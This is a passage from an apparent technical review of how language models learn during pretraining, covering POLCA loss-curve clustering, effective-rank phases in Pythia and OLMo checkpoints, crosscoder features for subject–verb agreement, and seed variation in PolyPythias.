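The researchers knew of two kinds of skill in advance, one defined by the digit's position, from thousands to ones, and the other by whether the digit receives a carry. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, the tens digit is 0 + 2 plus a 1 carried from 7 + 6. The loss curves differ clearly between positions but hardly at all between digits with and without a carry.

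Clustering the raw curves therefore largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. With POLCA, the first direction picked out the thousands digit, and the second gave a cluster in which 90 per cent of the digits received a carry. The third recovered carries into the thousands place. The table compares several methods by their purest carry cluster and by the share of their clusters whose breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss levels off.

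| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in raw loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Squared gradient along each direction | 66.4% | 28.4% |
| Loss change due to single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The result for raw loss is close to chance, since about 47 per cent of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry when the numbers are random. POLCA had more chances to find a pure cluster, because it clusters each direction separately. But every cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, so luck can't plausibly explain one that was 97 per cent pure. That cluster also held about three quarters of the carry digits that HDBSCAN hadn't labelled as outliers.

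Random directions worked almost as well for identifying carrying, so dividing the loss seems to matter more for this result than choosing the right directions. But random directions gave hardly any late breakthroughs, and Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that the high share of them under POLCA comes mostly from how they chose the directions. The number of breakthroughs therefore depends partly on the measure.

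Their dates are also uncertain. The paper plots the drops without listing when each occurred, and it places the start of a breakthrough at the step t where this expression is largest:

$$f(t+\Delta)-2f(t)+f(t-\Delta)$$

Here f is an example's raw or projected loss, and Δ is 100 steps. On a falling curve, this rule marks the end of a drop. Suppose the projected loss is 0 until step 950, falls steadily to −1 by step 1,050 and then stays there. The expression is −1 at step 950 and +1 at step 1,050, so the breakthrough counts as late even though it began before step 1,000. Unless the researchers' code reverses the sign, fewer than 35.5 per cent of clusters may have begun to improve after step 1,000.

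### Grammatical clusters in Wikipedia text

For the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. It saw about 115 million tokens in 14,000 steps, and they followed the loss on 12,600 tokens at intervals of 200 steps. They started with 30 directions and discarded four that raised the average loss. (They report a new direction every 750 steps, which would give at most 19 in a run of this length.)

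Nobody had defined the skills beforehand, so software tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A cluster got a simple label if one or two parts of speech made up 70 per cent of its members at one of these four positions. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster that met this rule. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the ten most central examples.

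One direction had separate clusters for commas after a parenthetical phrase, for repeated line breaks, and for words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction split phrases after a comma into noun phrases that rename the noun before them and other phrases, such as list items. One group's projected loss rose as the other's fell, much as training on the dog at one stage harmed predictions for the sparrow.

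Clustering the raw loss found only two groups, the filler tokens that pad short texts and the later parts of nouns that span several tokens. Neither showed a breakthrough except very early in training. POLCA finds more varied groups, but their labels are weaker evidence than the carry test because the paper doesn't report how often random groups of tokens would get a simple label. Five of the six directions it illustrates also include a cluster of line breaks or padding, which a model could group without knowing any grammar.

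### Learned together or by the same mechanism?

Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that examples whose losses change at the same time and in the same direction probably require the same skill. Timing alone would be a poor guide to shared skills, because Chang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. Their models' predictions first resembled the overall frequencies of tokens, then those of pairs, then those of longer sequences. Two equally frequent tokens may therefore have similar loss curves even if the model predicts them in unrelated ways. A token's part of speech explained little about when a model learned it after Chang and colleagues accounted for frequency and other simple statistics, so some of the grammatical clusters could reflect how common their tokens are.

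Equal difficulty could have the same effect. In the study of 91 small tasks, Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of combined tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. When they left out other combined tasks and based the predictions only on simple ones, the average error rose by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Combined tasks evidently share something that the simple tasks don't capture, which might be a mechanism for chaining steps together or just similar difficulty.

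The carry experiment partly answers this objection. Among tens and hundreds digits, those with a carry are about as common as those without, and the two groups' raw losses fall at nearly the same times, yet POLCA separated them. The direction of movement therefore provides information that frequency and timing don't.

But that information may not concern a mechanism for carrying. If movement along some direction raises the digits in the model's answers by one, the loss would fall on digits that need a carry and rise on the others, even if the model can't yet tell when to carry. Before clustering, POLCA removes tokens whose projected loss rises (on average 2,361 of the 5,000 for each direction), so the remaining tokens might already be mostly carry digits. The share of carry digits among them would show how much the clustering itself contributes.

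The English experiment has no control for frequency or difficulty. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report repeating either experiment with other seeds or interfering with a direction to see which predictions get worse.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interfered with carrying in transformers trained on binary addition. Linear classifiers trained on the activations could detect carries in part of the sum before the loss began to fall. Removing the carry direction from the activations lowered accuracy more than removing a random direction did, by 41 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and 75 points with 64-bit numbers. Removing the direction for a bit of the first number made no difference with 16-bit numbers, so detecting a feature doesn't establish that the network relies on it.

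The equivalent test for POLCA would undo the weights' movement along the carry direction and check whether performance drops most on digits with a carry. POLCA would probably miss the early carries that Naidu and colleagues detected, because a feature that doesn't yet affect the loss adds nothing to the projected loss.

### Why loss curves can't date a split

Loss curves can show when the loss on a group of examples fell, but not when the network began to treat the group's members differently.

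In the linear network that learned the properties of a dog, a cat, an oak and a rose, all four items have the same loss curve because the hierarchy is symmetrical. Clustering the raw curves would put them in one group, although their hidden activations split twice. POLCA would help only in part. Along the direction in which the dog–cat mode grows, the losses on the dog and the cat fall together, while those on the oak and the rose don't change. POLCA would therefore put the dog and the cat in the same cluster because of the change that moves their activations apart.

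A researcher could cluster the loss curves up to a given checkpoint, then repeat this for later checkpoints. Two tokens whose losses fell together until step 5,000 and then diverged would first share a cluster and later separate. But this would show when the model's performance on the tokens diverged, which could be well after their activations did. It also couldn't establish whether similarity changed before ability, because both would be measured from the same loss curves. The covariance of losses under disturbed weights avoids the first problem, since it is measured at a single checkpoint.

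POLCA also requires closely spaced checkpoints, because its formula approximates the loss between neighbouring ones. The arithmetic experiment's checkpoints were 5 or 20 steps apart (the paper gives both figures), while Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect wider spacing to weaken the signal. They also expect the Hessian calculations to require too much computation for larger models without a more efficient way of choosing directions.

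## Activations in Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Perturbing a model's weights and recording its losses takes too much computation for large models. The search for clusters in a single checkpoint of Pythia-14M took up to five days on 16 GPUs. Collecting activations takes only one pass over the probe set, so researchers can do it at dozens of checkpoints of models hundreds of times larger. They often summarize the activations at each checkpoint in one or two numbers.

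This reduction relies on a fact from linear algebra. Suppose a table F holds the centred activations of M inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each of d neurons. The dot products between inputs, divided by M, form a similarity matrix, G = FFᵀ/M. The covariance matrix Σ = FᵀF/M describes how the neurons vary together. If v is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue σ, then

$$G(Fv)=\tfrac1M FF^{\mathsf T}Fv=F(\Sigma v)=\sigma\,(Fv)$$

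so G has the same eigenvalue. The two matrices share all their non-zero eigenvalues, each of which is the variance of the activations along one direction. For 15,000 inputs and the 5,120 neurons in a layer of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, G has 225 million entries and Σ only about 26 million.

### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, summarise the eigenvalues in two ways. Let p_i be the share of the total variance that lies along direction i. The effective rank, which they call RankMe, is

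$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The first statistic is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if it is spread evenly over all d directions. The second, α, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink when ranked from largest to smallest, assuming that the i-th is proportional to i^(−α). A larger α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

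Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the effective rank is 2 and α is 0. If the first two inputs move to (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the eigenvalues become 4.5 and 0.5. The first direction now has 90 per cent of the variance, the effective rank drops to 1.38, and α rises to 3.17. In larger layers, small changes in α have a large effect on the effective rank. With 1,000 directions, it is about 180 when α is 1 and about 5 when α is 2.

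### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues computed both statistics for Pythia models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters and for the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. Their inputs were 15,000 passages of web text, up to 512 tokens long, and they used the last layer's activations at each passage's last token. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and then fell again:

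| Phase | Effective rank | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Produces repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Rises two- to threefold | Increasingly predicts tokens from short preceding sequences |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Answers many more factual questions correctly |

The same pattern appeared in the intermediate layers, in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters, and with other texts, passage lengths and numbers of passages. A long training run may have more than three phases, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

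The warmup phase coincides with the period when the learning rate rises to its maximum. In Pythia, this period ends at step 1,430, according to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues show the later phase boundaries on plots but don't give step numbers or a threshold that defines them. The phases are therefore useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine, but their boundaries can't be compared precisely with the onset of an ability.

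### What connects the phases to abilities

Li and colleagues measured how much a model relies on short sequences by comparing its predictions with those of a counting method. The method finds the longest ending of the current context that also occurs in the training text, then counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 89 per cent of these endings were at most five tokens long. The correlation between the Pythia models' probabilities and the counts rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

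Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time this correlation levelled off, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to use longer contexts. But TriviaQA requires a model to generate the answer, so accuracy can jump long after the probability of the right answer has begun to rise. On SciQ, where the model chooses among four answers to a science question, accuracy improved throughout both phases. The loss on the correct TriviaQA answers would show whether the ability to answer those questions also began to develop earlier.

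Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89 depending on the model. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because accuracy rises over most of training and neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent observations. The negative correlation probably comes mainly from the later checkpoints, since accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising.

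Li and colleagues also restricted the 1-billion-parameter Pythia's activations to the 10 directions with the most variance, and its SciQ accuracy dropped from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent, slightly below chance. When they removed those 10 directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9 per cent. The models evidently rely on many weak directions. This makes it harder to argue that concentrating variance in the dominant directions improves SciQ accuracy, because accuracy stays high without the strongest ones.

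A small linear model offers a possible explanation for the phases. It learns to sort inputs into classes, some much more common than others, and has fewer hidden dimensions than classes. The common classes separate first. The activations then spread out as the model grows more confident about these classes, which raises the effective rank. Finally the rare classes separate, but the model has no spare dimensions and reuses the dominant ones, so the effective rank falls. This last phase disappears if the classes are equally common, if the model has enough dimensions, or if training minimises squared error instead of the usual classification loss.

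In this model, new clusters therefore form during the compression phase. Language models also have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions, and some tokens are much more common than others, so the explanation could apply to them too. But the theory assumes a linear network in which learning from one input doesn't affect another, which rules out much of what similarity between inputs usually means. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

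A fall in effective rank can also accompany either a gain or a loss in ability, depending on how one measures ability. In an 8-billion-parameter model, effective rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before this training when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.

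### The same eigenvalues, different groups

Neither statistic shows which inputs the model groups together. In the earlier example, "Tuesday" and "Friday" start at (1, 0), and "March" and "July" at (−1, 0). When the weekdays move to (1, 1) and (1, −1), the effective rank rises from 1 to 1.89. If the months had separated in the same way instead of the weekdays, the eigenvalues would be the same. Random scatter around the two original clusters can also raise the effective rank. An expansion may therefore reflect many splits, one large split, or noise unrelated to clusters.

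The missing information is in the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which have one entry per input. These are the vectors Fv from the calculation above, so a researcher who already has the covariance matrix can obtain the leading ones with little extra computation. In the example, the second eigenvector has opposite signs for "Tuesday" and "Friday" and zeros for both months, which identifies the pair that split. A probe set with known categories would make the phases much easier to interpret than random passages of web text, because nobody knows in advance which random passages should belong together.

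### Features shared by several checkpoints

Another approach is to look for groups of inputs that a model represents at several checkpoints. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint can't do this directly, because their features have no natural correspondence. A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints at once. For a token in its context, with activations x_c at checkpoint c, it computes

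$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{c}\,x_c+b\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{c}\,f+b_c$$

Here f lists how active each feature is, and x̂_c is the reconstruction of the activations at checkpoint c. Each feature has a separate direction for every checkpoint, given by a column of W_dec. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large contributions from features, so a feature that isn't needed at a checkpoint gets a direction of almost zero length there.

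The inputs that activate a feature form a group, and an input can belong to several groups. Because f is the same for all checkpoints, a group's members can't change during training, but how strongly the model represents the group can. A split in a cluster would therefore have to appear as one feature fading while others grow.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to study how models learn subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". To select checkpoints, they plotted accuracy on an agreement benchmark and the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints. They then chose points where either changed sharply, plus the final checkpoint:

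| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM (multilingual), 1 billion parameters | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The Pythia figures are apparently based on 2 million tokens per step, so they would correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Accuracy rose from near 50 per cent to above 90 over the first three checkpoints. In all three models, the activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

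Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three of these checkpoints at a time. Three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. To find the features that matter for agreement, they estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much switching it off changes the log-probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the right one. The relative indirect effect then compares checkpoints:

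$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{|\mathrm{IE}_1|+|\mathrm{IE}_2|+|\mathrm{IE}_3|}$$

If switching off a feature changes the difference by 0.2, 0.6 and −0.2 at three checkpoints, the relative effects are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. These are based on absolute values, so they don't show that the feature has gone from helping to harming. They also don't show how large the original effects are, so Bayazit and colleagues first select the features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

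For Pythia, these are some of the selected features, with their relative effects:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
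| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words or endings tended to become less important, while features for grammatical categories became more so. Accuracy was about the same at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it had been partly replaced. Many of the most important features were shared between the two points, while others mattered at only one.

In BLOOM, several early features responded to only one language, including one for English main verbs. By the end of training, the most important features for different languages overlapped more, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Much of Hindi's overlap with the others came from punctuation features. The English–Japanese model discussed earlier also linked its two languages late in training.

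These results are better evidence for the order in which features became important than for when each one did. Pythia has 140 saved checkpoints between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and the feature for prepositions could have become important at any of them. The researchers named features by reading the texts that activate them most, which is partly subjective, and they found early features harder to interpret. They also estimated indirect effects from gradients, without switching off every feature, and caution that this method doesn't strictly guarantee that a feature has a causal role.

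Broad word categories already exist in Pythia's weights when features for single words matter most for agreement, so the shift from single words to categories need not contradict the broad-to-fine order of the linear network. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its last hidden state (the last layer's activations) by a vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary. He and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from these vectors. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the typical category became recognisable at step 512, or about 1 billion tokens.

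### A turning point near step 1,000

Crosscoders can also cover many more checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, including all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and then persisted. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between about steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

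The induction features appear much later than step 128, when the influence between induction tokens began to grow in Pythia-14M. The two models differ greatly in size, and the measures differ too. A crosscoder on one middle layer detects a feature once it makes up a noticeable part of that layer's activations, while influence can reflect a small shared effect on the loss from anywhere in the network.

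Ge and colleagues also found that most features in the smaller model turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000. All the directions could have rotated together, which would leave the similarities between inputs unchanged. Comparing the similarity matrices from just before and after the turn would show how much of it was a common rotation.

The direction that represents a concept can change during training, which matters for any study that looks for a finished model's features at earlier checkpoints. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of its labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 per cent were active at the end. The final share was bound to be high because the autoencoder learned its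 features from that checkpoint. The low early share may mean only that the model represented the same concepts along other directions. The share also fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and then rose by 56 in the next 10,000, and the model's knowledge itself is unlikely to have changed that way. Sawmya and colleagues rotated models of different sizes into alignment before comparing them, but they describe no such step for checkpoints, so their dates are not good evidence of when the concepts formed.

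### Distinctions that the outputs don't yet show

He and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that a language model can represent a distinction internally before it can use it. At each checkpoint, they trained a classifier to tell from the last hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the classifier was almost perfect on simple sentences by step 512, when the model still chose between the singular and plural verb at random. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, so the hidden state contained something the model had computed.

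Their explanation is that the hidden state can separate singular from plural along a direction that the output weights don't yet use. In the three Pythia sizes they studied, these weights reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. On general text, at least in the 1-billion-parameter model, output weights from step 1,000 predicted better from step 256's hidden states than step 256's own output weights did. But for the verbs at step 512 in the larger model, no intermediate checkpoint's output weights did better than chance. So the hidden states must also have changed before the model could choose the right verb.

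To test the role of the output weights, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights. Three differed only in how fast the output weights learned. On a simpler task, predicting how common the next token is, the gap between a classifier and the model's own predictions closed by step 1,024 at the normal speed and at four times that speed, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the speed. The final losses were almost the same. Halving the learning-rate warmup in the fourth model didn't noticeably change when the output weights developed. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that an ability can appear earlier or later without much change in what the model eventually learns.

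A classifier can find a distinction even when the hidden states don't cluster by it. The classifier picks out the most useful direction among 4,096, while the cosine between two hidden states depends on all of them. Singular and plural subjects could differ reliably along one direction and still be no more similar within each group than between groups. To establish that a cluster came first, a researcher would also need to measure the similarities.

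### How well the dates repeat

Most of these dates come from one training run per model. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs for each of five Pythia sizes, with different starting weights and different batches of text, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. They described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and used a hidden Markov model to assign it to one of five states. The table gives the average step at which runs moved from one state to the next, with the spread between seeds:

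| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

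In the four smaller sizes, the dates differ between runs by no more than a few thousand steps. At 410 million parameters they vary far more, even though the table leaves out two runs in which the loss spiked and accuracy dropped. In those two runs, the weight statistics departed from the usual sequence long before accuracy dropped.

These dates mark changes in the weights, not the appearance of clusters or the three phases. A method with five states will divide even a gradual change into stages, much as k-means set to two clusters always returns two. All the runs also follow the same learning-rate schedule, which may keep their dates close together.

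Van der Wal and colleagues provide evidence that bears more closely on input similarity. They trained classifiers on the activations to predict seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech. The classifiers' scores started to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. The curves had nearly the same shape in all five model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

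Runs with similar timing can still learn different things. On multiple-choice questions, chance-corrected agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because all the models started with the same wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Two runs could likewise form clusters at the same step but group different inputs. Computing similarity matrices for one probe set in all ten runs of a given size would show how much the runs vary in when clusters form and which inputs they contain.
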